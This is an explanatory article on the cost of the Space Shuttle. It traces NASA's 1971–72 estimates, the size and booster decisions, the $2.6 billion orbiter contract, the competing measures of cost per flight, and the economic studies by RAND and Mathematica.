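# The cost of the Space Shuttle: from the estimates and winning bid of 1972 to the cost of each flight

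## What was the Space Shuttle, and what does its cost per flight measure?

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that NASA, the US space agency, flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. It carried astronauts, satellites and laboratories into low Earth orbit and landed on a runway like a glider. Discussions of its cost usually compare two figures. In January 1972, the day after President Richard Nixon approved the project, NASA promised in a press package, *Planned Development of the Space Shuttle Vehicle* (1972), that a flight would cost less than $10 million. By the end of 2010, the United States had spent about $1.5 billion per flight, according to *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011).

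The ratio of $1.5 billion to $10 million, 150 to 1, greatly overstates how far NASA missed its estimate. The $10 million is in early-1970s prices and covers only the cost of flying, while the $1.5 billion is in 2010 prices and covers everything since 1971, including the design and construction of the vehicles.

### The hardware

Spaceflight before the Shuttle was expensive partly because little of the equipment was reused. Dethloff's *The Space Shuttle's First Flight* lists among its great costs the boosters and fuel tanks used up in each launch, and the capsule, which returned but could not fly again. The Shuttle was meant to end most of that waste. In his statement, reprinted in NASA's *President Nixon's 1972 Announcement on the Space Shuttle*, Nixon said most of the system would be recovered and used as many as 100 times, which might cut operating costs to a tenth of those of existing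 rockets.

The orbiter, the part most people call the Shuttle, was a winged craft 122 feet long with a crew cabin, a 60-foot cargo bay and three main engines. It returned from orbit with its engines and flew again. Two solid rocket boosters helped lift it off the pad, then dropped into the Atlantic, where ships retrieved them for reuse. A large external tank supplied the main engines with liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and burned up in the atmosphere after each launch. The tank was the only part of the vehicle that NASA did not reuse, according to its fact sheet *Space Shuttle Era Facts*.

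Every flight therefore needed a new tank. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, discussed this at length in *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973). NASA was by then planning 779 flights, each with its own tank, so even a small rise in the price of a tank would matter. The reusable parts had a less visible cost. People had to recover, inspect and refurbish them, and most of those people stayed on the payroll however often the Shuttle flew.

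The orbiter Columbia made the first flight on 12 April 1981, and Atlantis made the last in July 2011. Five orbiters flew in space. NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with its crew of seven, and built Endeavour to replace Challenger. NASA's figures for the individual orbiters add up to 135 flights, three of them in 2011, which leaves 132 to the end of 2010. Pielke counts 131 for the same period, but the difference is too small to change the figure of $1.5 billion per flight.

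### One-off costs and the cost of flying

Development cost is the one-off cost of designing, building and testing the first working system. NASA included two flight-test vehicles in the Shuttle's development cost and priced facilities and further orbiters separately. Acquisition cost is development cost plus the cost of buying the fleet and its facilities. In March 1972 NASA estimated development at $5.15 billion and acquisition at $8.1 billion.

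Operating cost is what NASA then spends, year after year, to fly the system. Some of it goes on things that a flight consumes, such as the tank and the propellant. The rest is fixed cost, yearly spending that stays much the same however many flights there are. (Readers of the 1972 press package should beware: NASA used "fixed costs" there for one-off purchases such as launch facilities.)

"Cost per flight" can mean at least three things, depending on how much of this spending one divides among the flights. Hanushek (1985) set out the options when NASA was deciding what to charge foreign and commercial customers. He was then deputy director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress. The CBO estimated all the measures for 1989, in 1982 dollars and assuming 24 flights.

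| Measure | What it counts | CBO estimate for 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost per flight | What one more flight adds to spending, with staff and facilities already in place | $42 million |
| Average operating cost per flight | A year's operating budget divided by that year's flights | $84 million |
| Programme cost per flight | All spending since the programme began, development included, divided by all flights | $150 million |

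The match in the last row is approximate because the CBO's "average full cost" also included a yearly charge for the use of capital. Hanushek gave two other measures that fall between these. The first was $76 million, the marginal cost plus the capital cost of an extra orbiter for paying customers. The second was $106 million, which came from spreading every cost except research and development across the flights.

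Each of these measures is valid for a different purpose. Marginal cost is the right guide for deciding whether to add or cancel a single mission, because the salaries and buildings will cost the same either way. Average operating cost suits a decision about whether to keep the system running at all. Programme cost per flight spreads the cost of the whole programme over its flights, but it is a poor guide to what to do next because ending flights would not recover the development money.

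Agencies have disputed which measure to use, because the choice affects whose budget looks expensive. In *Space Transportation* (1993), GAO recommended that NASA charge its planned space station, Freedom, the average cost of Shuttle flights in years when the station would be the main user. NASA refused, arguing that the Shuttle would still fly six to eight missions a year, so the station should be charged only the extra cost of its own flights. Both sides had a point, though it is hard to treat a program that uses most of the Shuttle's flights as an incidental user.

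### Why the average depends on the flight rate

A short formula connects the first two measures:

average operating cost per flight = F/n + v

Here F is the yearly fixed cost, n is the number of flights in the year and v is the marginal cost of a flight. The first term is each flight's share of the fixed cost, which grows when there are fewer flights.

A hypothetical launch system has a fixed cost of $3 billion a year and a marginal cost of $50 million per flight. At 50 flights a year, each flight bears $60 million of the fixed cost, so the average cost per flight is $110 million. At 10 flights the average is $350 million, and at 5 flights it is $650 million. The average rises almost sixfold even though no part has become more expensive and no worker has become slower. Flying 90% less often reduces the yearly bill by only about 41%, from $5.5 billion to $3.25 billion.

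Programme cost per flight also includes one-off spending, divided by the total number of flights the system ever makes. Suppose the invented system cost $30 billion to develop and buy, and flew 10 times a year for ten years. This would add $300 million to the cost of each of its 100 flights, for a programme cost of $650 million per flight. A critic could quote that figure and a defender could quote the marginal cost of $50 million, and both would be accurate.

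The CBO's estimates follow the formula exactly because the CBO took NASA's estimate of total operating cost and assumed that half of it was fixed, so the fit is not independent evidence about the Shuttle. Hanushek gave an average operating cost of $84 million per flight at 24 flights a year, $98 million at 18 and $126 million at 12. These figures imply a marginal cost of $42 million per flight and a fixed cost of about $1 billion a year.

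That assumption is questionable, because how much of a budget is fixed depends on how long managers have to adjust. Almost all of it is fixed over a month, but very little is over a decade. The CBO's estimates of the marginal cost ranged from $28 million, roughly NASA's figure, to $71 million. GAO reported in *Space Transportation* that by 1993 NASA was saying fixed costs made up about 90 percent of the operating cost of a flight. These were the costs of being able to fly eight or nine times a year, so they would have changed had NASA planned for a much larger or smaller programme. The formula therefore works well for modest changes around a planned rate but badly for large ones, which also change F.

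The average cost per flight is undefined for a year without flights, but spending continues. The Shuttle did not fly in 2004, while NASA was recovering from the loss of Columbia, and Pielke lists $4.4 billion of spending for that fiscal year.

### Dollars of different years

Then-year dollars are the amounts the government spent, without correction for inflation. Constant dollars are the same amounts converted to the prices of one stated year. The conversion multiplies each year's spending by the ratio of a price index in the stated year to the same index in the year of spending. Pielke used an index for the whole US economy published by the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget.

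Pielke's yearly table lists Shuttle spending in both then-year and 2010 dollars, so dividing the second figure by the first gives the conversion rate for any year. The 1971 entry is $78.5 million in then-year dollars and $348.12 million in 2010 dollars, so $1 in 1971 was worth about $4.43 in 2010. The rate is about $2.16 for 1981 and about $1.25 for 2000.

Adjusting for inflation can reverse a trend. Between 1981 and 2000, yearly Shuttle spending rose by a third in then-year dollars, from $2.25 billion to $3.01 billion, but fell by more than a fifth in 2010 dollars, from $4.86 billion to $3.78 billion. Pielke's yearly entries for the four decades to 2010 add up to about $124 billion in then-year dollars, or $192 billion in 2010 dollars.

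Inflation can also make a project that is on budget appear to have overrun. At the rates in Pielke's table, work that cost $1.00 in 1971 cost about $1.39 in 1976. A manager who spent that $1.39 had not exceeded an estimate in 1971 dollars, although the budget request was 39 percent larger. The term "current dollars" can add to the confusion. Pielke uses it for sums in the prices of the year they were spent. NASA used it in January 1972 for a forecast of $5.5 billion to be spent over the following six years, where it could have meant either prices at the time of the forecast or prices in each future year. GAO labeled the March 1972 estimates more clearly, as 1971 dollars.

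The gap between the promised and actual cost per flight shrinks when both are in the same prices and cover the same expenses. If the promised $10 million was also in 1971 prices, it equals about $44 million in 2010 dollars, and the gap falls from 150 times to about 34. The promise also left out acquisition. NASA expected 581 flights in March 1972, and spreading the $8.1 billion acquisition cost over all of them adds about $14 million to each. The 1972 plan thus implied a programme cost of roughly $24 million per flight, or about $106 million in 2010 dollars. The actual cost was about 14 times that, which is still an enormous overrun but less than a tenth of the unadjusted 150-fold gap.

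### A bid, an estimate and a cost per flight

Accounts of the Shuttle's cost often cite another figure from 1972, the $2.6 billion orbiter contract. According to *Astronautics and Aeronautics, 1972*, a NASA chronology, NASA chose the Space Division of North American Rockwell on 26 July 1972 to design, develop and produce the orbiter over six years and to make the parts of the Shuttle work together. Another Rockwell division was already developing the main engines under an earlier contract. NASA was to buy the boosters and the external tank later, and in August 1973 it picked Martin Marietta to build the tank, according to NASA's history of the programme.

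The orbiter contract was worth only about half of NASA's $5.15 billion development estimate, but the difference does not indicate an overrun, because the bid covered a defined piece of work and the estimate covered the whole programme. The company made its bid in competition with three other firms, while NASA made its estimate to persuade the president and Congress. The bid also did not cap what NASA would pay. Under the cost-plus contract, NASA would repay the contractor's allowable costs and add a fee, so most of any overrun would fall on NASA.

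Unlike the price of building the orbiter, cost per flight depends on what happens after the builders have finished. Rockwell could have delivered the orbiter for exactly $2.6 billion and a flight could still have cost many times $10 million, if fixed costs were high or flights were few. If the orbiter contract had doubled in cost, the extra $2.6 billion would have raised the programme cost per flight by about $4.5 million over the 581 flights that NASA expected, or by about $19 million over the 135 that it flew. The marginal cost of a flight would not have changed.

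## What did NASA and the winning contractor promise in 1971 and 1972?

In January 1972 NASA promised the press that each flight would cost $10 million, which was less ambitious than some people's hopes a few years earlier. In May 1969 Francis Clauser, who chaired Caltech's engineering college and had sat on a panel that reviewed the space programme, forecast that within ten years the average citizen could afford a trip to the Moon. His forecast appears in the National Space Society's online edition of *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history that T. A. Heppenheimer wrote for NASA in 1999.

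The optimism had some basis in experience. Heppenheimer points to the X-15, a rocket plane that made 198 powered flights between 1959 and 1968. NASA had only three X-15s, and a modest-sized ground crew handled most of the repairs. For the Shuttle, NASA initially planned a main engine that could start 100 times and run for a total of ten hours, about twenty times the life of the X-15's engine. But nobody had built such an engine yet. The X-15 also never reached orbit, so it had to survive far less heat during reentry than an orbiter would.

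At first most designers wanted a fully reusable Shuttle with two winged stages, each with a crew. The larger stage, the booster, would carry the orbiter part of the way up, release it and fly back to the launch site. According to Heppenheimer, the boosters that North American Rockwell and McDonnell Douglas proposed were somewhat larger than a Boeing 747, and each had 12 rocket engines plus ten or more jet engines for the flight home. Williamson's essay *Developing the Space Shuttle* reports that NASA thought it would need at least $10–12 billion to build such a system.

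In 1971 the aircraft maker Grumman estimated that a fully reusable Shuttle would cost $7.8 billion to develop and only $4.29 million per flight. McDonnell Douglas estimated $9.8 billion to develop its own version. Grumman warned against comparing such figures because each company had its own ground rules for weight, performance and cost. Even so, estimates for the same general idea ranged from under $8 billion to $12 billion, which suggests that nobody knew the cost precisely.

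### The limit on yearly spending

In May 1971 the Office of Management and Budget proposed to cap NASA's spending at $3.2 billion a year for the next five years. George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, responded with a plan that limited spending on the Shuttle to $1 billion in any year. Under an annual cap, a project's most expensive year matters more than its total cost. Grumman's fully reusable Shuttle would have needed $2.2 billion in its peak year, more than twice what Low's plan allowed.

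Grumman's designers found that they could shrink the orbiter and cut costs by moving its liquid hydrogen into two light, disposable tanks outside. Liquid hydrogen is a fourteenth as dense as water. It makes up about a seventh of the propellant by weight but nearly three-quarters by volume, so an orbiter that carries it inside needs a huge fuselage, all of which must survive re-entry.

The booster could also be smaller, because larger tanks let the orbiter do more of the climb itself. The booster could release the orbiter at about 7,000 feet per second instead of 9,750, and at the lower speed it would need less protection from heat. The two stages together would weigh 692,000 pounds empty, down from 1.02 million.

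Grumman estimated that using disposable tanks would cut development cost to $6.5 billion, peak spending to $1.85 billion a year, and the cost per flight slightly, to $4.22 million. The tanks would add $740,000 to each flight, but NASA would save more than that on propellant and on refurbishing the booster's heat protection. The estimate that the design would be cheaper both to develop and to fly deserves some suspicion, especially because Grumman hoped to build it, but the reasoning about weight held up. In May 1971 Max Faget, a designer at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, went further and drew an orbiter with all its main propellant in one external tank. By September the contractors had endorsed that arrangement, and the Shuttle flew with it.

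### Cheaper to build, dearer to fly

Even $1.85 billion was far above the limit, and further cuts in development cost raised the cost of flying. On 2 December 1971 the OMB sent Nixon a memorandum, which Heppenheimer reproduces in part, on the range of possible Shuttles. The design with the highest development cost, $12 billion, had a powered, reusable booster and orbiter and would cost $5 million per launch. The one with the lowest, $3 billion, was a small unpowered glider on top of a single-use rocket and would cost $30 million per launch.

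The first option would have cost $9 billion more at the start and saved $25 million per launch, so NASA would have needed 360 launches to recover the extra money. Discounting, which gives later savings less weight, would raise that number. The investment could look sensible if NASA expected 581 flights, as it did the following March. But an official who doubted such forecasts had good reason to prefer the glider, which would cost $6 billion in all over 100 flights, against $12.5 billion for the fully reusable system.

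Timing also mattered, because development would add to the budgets of the next few years, which the OMB had to balance, while the savings from cheap flights would not come until the 1980s. The OMB suspected that NASA's development estimates were perhaps 50 percent too low, and it had little reason to accept a certain expense in return for uncertain savings. Low complained that the OMB cared far more about short-range budget problems than about the nation's long-range future. His description was fair, but the OMB was also right to ask whether the flights would ever take place.

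The ceiling also affected the choice of materials. Titanium can withstand about 650 °F and aluminium only about 300 °F, so a titanium orbiter would need less heat protection. NASA's design studies suggested that it would weigh about 15 percent less than an aluminium one, including heat protection, and would cost less to refurbish between flights. But a titanium structure could cost up to three times as much to build, and the development risk was greater. NASA chose aluminium and covered it with thousands of silica tiles. Williamson reports that NASA expected the tiles to give the lowest overall cost, so it did not deliberately sacrifice later savings. In practice, workers had to cut and fit every tile individually, and each had its own number and documentation.

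### The five options of December 1971

In its memorandum, the OMB proposed a smaller Shuttle that would cost $4–5 billion over eight years. Its cargo bay would measure 10 by 30 feet and hold 30,000 pounds, which Heppenheimer says was enough for about 80 percent of the payloads of the larger designs. The Titan III, an existing expendable launcher, would carry the rest. Nixon accepted the proposal, and on 11 December his advisers told Low and James Fletcher, NASA's administrator, that NASA could have only this smaller Shuttle.

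Fletcher refused, and NASA spent the rest of the month comparing sizes. On 29 December he sent the results to Caspar Weinberger, the OMB's deputy director:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 2A | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bay (feet) | 10 × 30 | 12 × 40 | 14 × 45 | 14 × 50 | 15 × 60 |
| Maximum payload (pounds) | 30,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| Development cost ($ billion) | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
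| Operating cost per flight ($ million) | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Cost per pound of payload ($) | 220 | 223 | 167 | 115 | 118 |

Case 1 was the OMB's Shuttle and Case 4 was the one NASA wanted. Fletcher called Case 4 the "best buy" but recommended Case 2A because money was short. He and Low had privately agreed that they would accept a Shuttle slightly smaller than Case 2A.

On these figures, the largest Shuttle, Case 4, would cost only 17 percent more than Case 1, both to develop and to fly, but would carry more than twice the weight in a bay with four and a half times the volume. According to Williamson, NASA said that a smaller orbiter would do little to reduce the weight of the whole system, and so would do little to reduce its development cost.

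The bottom row of the table needs more caution because its figures are roughly the cost per flight divided by the maximum payload, which assumes that every flight carries a full load. (For Case 2 this gives $233, so the printed $223 may be a mistake.) A Case 4 Shuttle carrying only 30,000 pounds would cost about $257 per pound, more than Case 1 with a full load.

The OMB could not easily check any of this, because William Lilly, NASA's chief budget officer, had ordered that every answer to the OMB go through him. Donald Rice, the OMB official who argued hardest for a small Shuttle, turned to private sources among the contractors. He once presented a development cost of $4 billion and declined to say which company had supplied it. Low concluded that the figure came from North American Rockwell and left out the company's profit and NASA's own support costs. With those added, it matched numbers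 NASA had already shown.

### Why the full-size vehicle won

George Shultz, the director of the OMB, whom Nixon trusted, had to make the decision. At a meeting on 29 December, Shultz already thought only Case 4 made sense, but he did not insist because Rice objected strongly. One of Rice's economists, John Sullivan, had argued the day before that the Titan III was still more cost-effective than any Shuttle.

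Rice then asked NASA to consider a Shuttle with a 14-by-45-foot bay and a payload limit of 30,000 pounds. Fletcher replied on 3 January 1972 that such a Shuttle could not carry space station modules or supplies to a standard station orbit. It also could not lift 28 scientific and other payloads that a 45,000-pound version could. That evening Shultz approved Case 4, which NASA had stopped asking for.

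Three NASA officials later described the meeting to interviewers, but all had heard about it secondhand. Charles Donlan, who had been acting director of the Shuttle programme office, said Shultz saw that the 60-foot bay cost little more than the 45-foot one and told NASA to take the one it wanted. NASA put the difference at $500 million in development and $200,000 per flight. Lilly said Shultz telephoned Oskar Morgenstern of Mathematica, the firm behind NASA's economic study, before deciding. Heppenheimer gives that study little weight and thinks the promise of cheap flight rested on advances in engineering. Together, the accounts suggest that Shultz wanted reassurance that the project was reasonable and, once he had it, considered the extra cost of a larger vehicle small.

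The argument about lost payloads was weaker than it appeared, because some of the requirements behind it were not firm. NASA had accepted the 15-by-60-foot bay and the 65,000-pound payload in January 1971, when it needed the Air Force's support in Washington. In October David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, told Fletcher over lunch that he was uneasy about the Air Force's requirements. Fletcher wrote afterwards that both men considered the payload requirement "somewhat arbitrary", but he did not tell Rice or Weinberger. Telling them might not have changed the outcome, because NASA also wanted a large bay for its own station modules and planetary probes.

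Jobs helped win approval for the Shuttle. In November 1971 Fletcher had written to the White House that an early start would directly employ 8,800 people by the end of 1972 and 24,000 by the end of 1973. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy adviser, recalled that unemployment in closely contested states was very important to the president, who faced an election in 1972. Concern about jobs explains Nixon's support for a Shuttle better than it explains Shultz's choice of the largest version.

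### The choice of boosters

NASA now had approval for an orbiter but had not decided which boosters would lift it off the ground. NASA's *Space Shuttle*, a fact sheet of February 1972, gave the development cost as about $5.5 billion over six years. The estimate was based on "pressure-fed" liquid boosters, in which compressed gas pushes the propellants into the engine. These boosters need no pumps, but their tanks must be strong and heavy. The alternatives were a "pump-fed" booster, adapted from the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, and a pair of solid rockets.

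That February Shultz told Fletcher that the OMB expected NASA to keep within $5.5 billion. By March, NASA could no longer do so with either of the liquid designs. Sullivan set out the agency's new estimates in a memorandum to Rice, which Heppenheimer reproduces. All the figures are in millions of dollars:

| Type of booster and date of estimate | Orbiter | Main engine | Booster | Programme support | Total development cost | Cost per flight |
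|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-fed, 3 January | 3,058 | 450 | 1,390 | 602 | 5,500 | 7.7 |
| Pressure-fed, March | 3,660 | 580 | 1,400 | 570 | 6,210 | 9.3 |
| Pump-fed, March | 3,660 | 580 | 1,080 | 560 | 5,880 | 8.6 |
| Solid, March | 3,750 | 580 | 350 | 470 | 5,150 | 10.4 |

The first two rows describe the same kind of booster. The estimate for that design rose by $710 million, or 13 percent, in ten weeks, before NASA had chosen a company to build the orbiter. The boosters accounted for only $10 million of the increase. Most of it came from the orbiter, including $260 million for extra rockets that might help the crew escape in an emergency. NASA soon dropped these rockets, but the pump-fed design would still have cost about $5.6 billion without them, so only the design with solid boosters met the limit.

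Solid boosters were cheap to develop because the Air Force already used large ones on the Titan III. That experience also made their cost estimates more reliable than those for liquid boosters. Aviation Week (1972) reported on 20 March that NASA had selected recoverable solid rockets to cut development costs.

Solid boosters were cheaper to develop but made each flight more expensive. Compared with pressure-fed boosters, they saved $1,060 million in development and added $1.1 million per flight, so they would remain the cheaper choice for more than 960 flights. Compared with the pump-fed booster, they saved $730 million and added $1.8 million per flight, so their advantage would disappear after about 405 flights. Over the 581 flights NASA planned, the pump-fed booster would have been cheaper by roughly $300 million.

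This does not prove that NASA chose badly. Discounting favours solid boosters because their savings come first. NASA also had to consider the damage to boosters that fell into the sea. A liquid booster has thin walls and is expensive to replace, while a solid booster's thick casing can survive the landing, and losing a few would not ruin the programme. As late as January, a NASA official had said that the agency did not expect to recover solid boosters. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and its contractors then found that reusing them would cut the cost per flight to around $10 million.

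The main objections to solid rockets concerned safety. Nobody can shut one down once it is burning, and industry had test-fired only nine of the size NASA wanted. McDonnell Douglas recommended solids but warned that hot gas might burn through a casing next to the tank or the orbiter, perhaps with no time for the crew to escape. A leak of this kind destroyed Challenger in 1986.

Lilly arrived at the final figure of $5.15 billion when he reviewed the estimates. Dale Myers, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programmes, insisted that he could accept nothing below $5.34 billion, but Low sided with Lilly and persuaded Myers to accept the lower figure. Meanwhile, the estimated cost of a flight had risen by more than a third since the start of January, to $10.4 million. This was already slightly above the $10 million limit NASA had announced to the press.

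### The competition to build the orbiter

NASA asked companies for proposals on 17 March 1972, two days after it announced the choice of solid boosters. Four replied by the deadline of 12 May: North American Rockwell, Grumman, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed. A board of NASA and Air Force officials scored the proposals. According to Williamson, the board considered engineering, manufacturing and testing, ease of maintenance, key staff, and methods of management and procurement. Fletcher, Low and Richard McCurdy, a senior NASA manager, then questioned the companies and made the final choice on 26 July.

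North American Rockwell had the highest overall score and the lowest price. Its orbiter was the lightest of the four, and Fletcher praised its access for maintenance. The company also planned to hire people more gradually than its rivals. McCurdy thought this was the real source of its low cost, since it needed the fewest years of labour. Heppenheimer quotes Low on "the universal opinion that North American, indeed, will wind up with the lowest cost". Low was comparing the four companies, and North American could cost less than the others would have and still exceed its own bid.

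Grumman came second. It had the best technical score, with detailed drawings to support its weight estimates, but its price was higher than NASA liked. Fletcher blamed the price on a plan to hire workers very quickly, which might have committed money to a design before engineers had settled it. McDonnell Douglas came third, with a relatively high price and a proposal that seemed to come from two separate companies. When Low met its executives, they could not tell him who the chief engineer would be.

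Lockheed came last, although its bid was the second lowest, only $40 million (about 1.5 percent of the eventual contract) above North American's. Its orbiter was heavy, and the company had never built a spacecraft for astronauts. McCurdy said that NASA had "ended up not believing their proposal on costs". Heppenheimer thought the offer looked like an attempt at "buying in", or bidding below the likely cost to win the work. NASA therefore knew that a low bid could be unrealistic, and it did not choose on price alone, but it accepted the lowest bid, North American's.

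Jean Westwood, who chaired the Democratic National Committee, soon accused Nixon of using the contract to help his re-election. She pointed out that five of the company's directors had given money to his 1968 campaign, mostly in donations of about $1,000. A more serious concern was that Myers, who had appointed the members of the evaluation board, had spent his career at North American. But Low wrote that Myers had given up all his connections with the company, and Myers took no part in the final decision. Low also found the White House's lack of interest in the choice "remarkable", and three of the four bidders told him that the competition was the fairest they had ever entered.

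### What the $2.6 billion covered

NASA gave the $2.6 billion figure when it selected the company for negotiations. *Astronautics and Aeronautics, 1972* lists $540 million of it for the first two years. The cost-plus contract included a fixed fee and an award fee that depended on how well NASA thought the company had performed. The schedule called for test flights in the atmosphere from 1976, crewed orbital flights from 1978, and a complete working system by 1980.

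In March NASA had allowed $3.75 billion for the orbiter, over a billion more than the contract. The difference is not necessarily a saving, because the two figures may not cover the same work. A company competing for a cost-plus contract also has a reason to estimate costs optimistically, since the buyer will pay most of any overrun.

North American Rockwell's bid priced the orbiter's development but did not promise a cost per flight. The estimate of $10.4 million per flight came from NASA. The board considered how easily crews could maintain each design, and NASA liked North American's analysis of how to prepare an orbiter quickly for its next flight, but the company did not commit to doing that work at a fixed price.

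### Engines, boosters and tank

In July 1971, NASA had chosen Rocketdyne, another division of North American Rockwell, to develop the main engines. A rival, Pratt & Whitney, challenged the decision before Elmer Staats, the head of GAO, and argued among other things that Rocketdyne's design risked a cost overrun. Staats rejected the complaint on 31 March 1972 and found that Rocketdyne had supported its estimates well. By then NASA's own estimate for the engine had risen 29 percent since the start of January, from $450 million to $580 million. The dispute delayed the start of development by nine months, according to Williamson.

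In 1973 NASA chose Thiokol to build the solid rocket motors. Its evaluators had judged Thiokol, Lockheed and United Technologies a "standoff", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Rejected Seamless Rocket to Save Money*. Lockheed was the strongest of the three technically and Thiokol the weakest, but Thiokol led in management. A fourth bidder, Aerojet, scored well below them and offered no saving. In March 1973 Rockwell hired two companies that had lost the orbiter competition, Grumman to build the wing and McDonnell Douglas to build the rockets for manoeuvring in orbit.

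Martin Marietta beat Boeing, Chrysler and McDonnell Douglas to the external tank contract. NASA's *50 Years Ago* gives the contract's initial value as $107 million for three test tanks and six flight tanks, with work running through 1978. The 581 flights in NASA's 1972 plan would have needed another 575 tanks, whose price was not yet settled.

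## How did the Shuttle's economic case work, and what did auditors doubt?

NASA's plan called for 581 flights, and only frequent flying could repay the cost of developing a reusable vehicle. In 1970, analysts began trying to work out how many flights that would take. Their answers depended heavily on the cost of the satellites that the Shuttle would carry.

### RAND's estimate of 1970

RAND, a research institute, studied the Shuttle's economics for the Air Force while NASA still wanted the fully reusable, two-stage design. In *The Space Shuttle as an Element in the National Space Program*, Shaver, Dreyfuss and colleagues (1970) estimated that this design would cost about $9 billion to develop. The Space Task Group, a panel Nixon had appointed to plan for the years after Apollo, had assumed $5 billion.

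RAND's team priced eight possible national space plans up to 1990, each with a Shuttle and with expendable rockets instead. The Shuttle saved money under only one plan, which had the earliest start dates and called for a space station in 1977 and a base on the Moon in 1983. The saving was $2.8 billion, before discounting, out of total spending of $141 billion. An overrun of about a third on development would have eliminated that saving. The plan would also have pushed the civilian space budget above $7 billion in 1975, about double its level at the time.

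Supporters often replied that the Shuttle would make satellites cheaper too. Keeping a satellite light is expensive, and with lifting capacity to spare, designers could use heavier and simpler parts. Astronauts might also repair satellites in orbit or bring them back to Earth for reuse. Shaver and colleagues put the saving from redesign at $150–200 million a year, and guessed that recovery and repair would save about as much. They warned against adding the two savings, because some of the same satellites would be made cheaper by both methods. They saw long-term merit in a Shuttle but advised the government to judge it mainly by criteria other than cost.

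### How Mathematica compared the launch systems

NASA commissioned its own economic study from the consulting firm Mathematica in June 1970. Heiss and Morgenstern (1972), who directed the study, reported its final results in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, dated 31 January 1972. Shultz had approved the full-size Shuttle four weeks earlier, so only their previous work and advice can have influenced him.

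They began with a mission model, a list of the flights that NASA, the military and other users would want between 1979 and 1990. The smaller of their two main models had 514 Shuttle flights, or 43 a year. The larger had 624, or 52 a year, because it included some military missions that particularly suited the Shuttle. These rates looked reasonable compared with those of the 1960s. The United States averaged 51 launches a year in 1964–69, according to *Space Shuttle: A Case Study in Economic Analysis* (1976), a later account of the study by Byron Theurer, an Air Force officer who had worked on NASA's Shuttle Task Team.

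The next step was to price the same missions under each launch system:

- the expendable rockets already in use
- a new family of expendable rockets, based mostly on the Titan III
- a Shuttle with a "space tug", a reusable rocket stage that would move satellites between the Shuttle's low orbit and higher ones.

Heiss and Morgenstern also looked at dozens of Shuttle designs and at a small glider on an expendable rocket. Because every system had to do the same work, they could compare costs without deciding what any mission was worth. They included the cost of the satellites as well as the rockets, since a satellite built for the Shuttle might be cheaper than one built for a Titan.

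They then subtracted one system's costs from another's, year by year. On their figures for 514 flights, the Shuttle would cost $3.0 billion more than the new expendables from 1972 to 1978 and $8.1 billion less from 1979 to 1990, for a net saving of $5.0 billion in 1970 dollars.

### What the discount rate did to the savings

A saving in 1985 is worth less than the same sum in 1972, even without inflation, because the government could have put the money to other uses in the meantime. Discounting allows for this with a simple formula:

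present value = cost or saving / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the money is spent or saved. Heiss and Morgenstern used a rate of 10 percent, which the OMB recommended. At that rate, a dollar in 1980 is worth 42 cents in 1971, and a dollar in 1990 is worth 16 cents.

Applying the formula to their yearly figures reduces the extra spending of $3.0 billion to a 1971 value of about $1.98 billion. The savings of $8.1 billion come later, so they shrink much more, to about $2.25 billion. The Shuttle's advantage over the new expendables therefore falls from $5.0 billion to less than $0.3 billion. Theurer expresses the same result as a return of about 11.5 percent on the extra investment, just above the required 10 percent.

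The report's main finding looked more favorable. Heiss and Morgenstern calculated the most NASA could spend on developing and buying the system and still recover the money through discounted savings. The limit was $10.2 billion for 514 flights and $13.9 billion for 624. They expected the actual cost to be $7.5 billion, including five orbiters, the tug and a second launch site. They appear to have calculated the savings against the existing rockets, which cost more than the new expendables would have.

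The limit rose almost in proportion to the number of flights. At 514 flights it was just under $20 million per flight, so an investment of $7.5 billion would need about 380 flights over twelve years to pay for itself. Heiss and Morgenstern put the break-even rate at about 30 flights a year for the smaller mission model and 25 for the larger one. They concluded, in capital letters, that the Shuttle was economically justified.

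The discount rate also influenced the choice of boosters. Heiss and Morgenstern found that solid boosters and the more expensive pressure-fed ones were about equally good at 10 percent. At 5 percent the pressure-fed boosters were better because their flights were cheaper. At 15 percent the version with solid boosters was possibly the only Shuttle worth building. Theurer, an engineer by background, found it very interesting that an economist's number could affect a technical decision more than any engineering estimate did.

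### Where the savings came from

Public discussion of the Shuttle concentrated on cheap launches, but the tables in Mathematica's report give launches a surprisingly small role. They show these totals for the 514-flight model, in billions of 1970 dollars before discounting:

| | Existing expendables | New expendables | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and buying launch vehicles | 1.6 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
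| Launches | 10.6 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Satellites and other payloads | 29.8 | 29.0 | 22.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 39.7 | 34.7 |

The Shuttle would have cut launch costs by more than half compared with existing rockets, but developing and buying it would have used up that saving, so space transport would have cost about $12.2 billion either way. The whole advantage of $7.3 billion came from cheaper payloads. Compared with the new expendable rockets, transport by Shuttle would have cost about $1.5 billion more.

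Much of the expected saving on payloads came from reusing satellites. Heiss and Morgenstern assumed that NASA could retrieve a satellite and refurbish it for 39 percent of the price of a new one, with a likely range of 30 to 50 percent. Lockheed and the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, supplied the estimates. Theurer says that analysts checked these estimates against detailed preliminary designs for a few satellites. However, nobody had yet retrieved a satellite and flown it again.

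RAND had expected much smaller payload savings. A saving of $7.4 billion over twelve years is about $600 million a year, while RAND's two estimates together came to at most $400 million a year. The comparison is rough because the mission lists differed, but RAND also had a theoretical reason for caution. Its analyst Carl Builder had calculated that if launch costs fell by 90 percent and designers adapted their satellites to suit, two-thirds of the total saving would come from the launches and only a third from the satellites. His calculation left out retrieval and reuse, which were central to Mathematica's case.

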